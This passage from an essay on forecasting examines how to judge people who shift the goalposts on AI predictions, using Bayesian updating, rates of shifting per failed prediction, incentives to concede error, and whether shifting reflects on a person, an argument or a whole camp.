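The pessimist should lower their estimate of the yearly risk after a few years without the predicted event. Five such years in a row have a 33% chance if the yearly risk is 20%, and a 90% chance if it is 2%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the 20% figure only a 27% chance. Keeping the 20% figure unchanged would therefore be a mistake, though moving the date is not a mistake in itself. Outsiders can see whether the pessimist has changed the figure only if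 the pessimist publishes it.

### Punishing people who make predictions

Someone who never makes a checkable prediction never has to shift the goalposts. Suppose two commentators are equally reliable. One makes 20 dated predictions, six of which fail, and shifts the goalposts after two of those failures. The other says only that AI will bring "profound change" and that people should take the risks seriously. An outsider who judges them by counting shifts will wrongly conclude that the second is more reliable.

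The remedy is to count shifts as a share of failed predictions and to draw no conclusion from the cue about people who made no predictions. By this measure, the first commentator shifted after a third of their failed predictions, a lower rate than even the reliable reasoners in the example. The first commentator's 14 successful predictions are also some evidence of reliable reasoning, and the second commentator has none.

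Harsh penalties for wrong predictions may also produce more goalpost shifting. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes people who think that a single contrary observation destroys a theory, and who therefore have to argue every one away. He recommends lowering one's confidence a little each time and waiting for more evidence. Forecasters have the same incentive to argue away a miss when their audience treats every miss as a disgrace, and less of one when the audience gives credit for conceding.

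Audiences that dislike any change of mind would also punish the best forecasters, who changed their estimates about four times per question in the tournament. Atanasov and colleagues mention that politicians tend to say their views have "evolved", apparently because they think the public prefers gradual change. Caplan instead called GPT-4's exam result "Biblical" and publicly withdrew his forecast. If outsiders remember only that his 2023 forecast was wrong, the next skeptic will have less reason to be so frank.

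### A person, an argument or a camp

Goalpost shifting most directly affects the skeptic's argument. Under the symmetry test, a skeptic who drops a test once a machine passes it can no longer cite earlier failures on it as evidence, whether the skeptic was careless, dishonest or mistaken. The rest of the argument is as strong as it was before. Dreyfus gave too little weight to MacHack's progress, but that doesn't affect whether he was right that everyday language would be hard for the computers of the 1960s.

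Trust in a person matters only when readers have to take their word for something. When Marcus writes that a model makes illegal chess moves, anyone who knows the rules can check the game, so his habits as a forecaster don't matter. But when he says that the errors come from a flaw that more data won't fix, most readers can only rely on his judgment. If he has shifted the goalposts on a similar question, that is a fair reason to be slightly more cautious, because judgments about what language models will be able to do resemble one another, but a poor reason to doubt him on an unrelated subject such as copyright law.

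Goalpost shifting is least informative about a whole camp. Tetlock's evidence is about a style of thinking, and people with a strong need for tidy answers could turn up among skeptics, pessimists and enthusiasts alike. If 100 skeptics each had one failed prediction and shifted the goalposts at the reliable reasoner's rate of 40%, a critic could collect about 40 examples, which would look damning together. The critic could collect just as many from 100 enthusiasts with the same rate.

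To compare how often each camp shifts goalposts, someone would have to count the failed predictions and the shifts on both sides, searching both records equally hard. Nobody appears to have done this for AI. The best-documented examples come from skeptics and from Kurzweil because they wrote down their predictions and attracted critics willing to check them.
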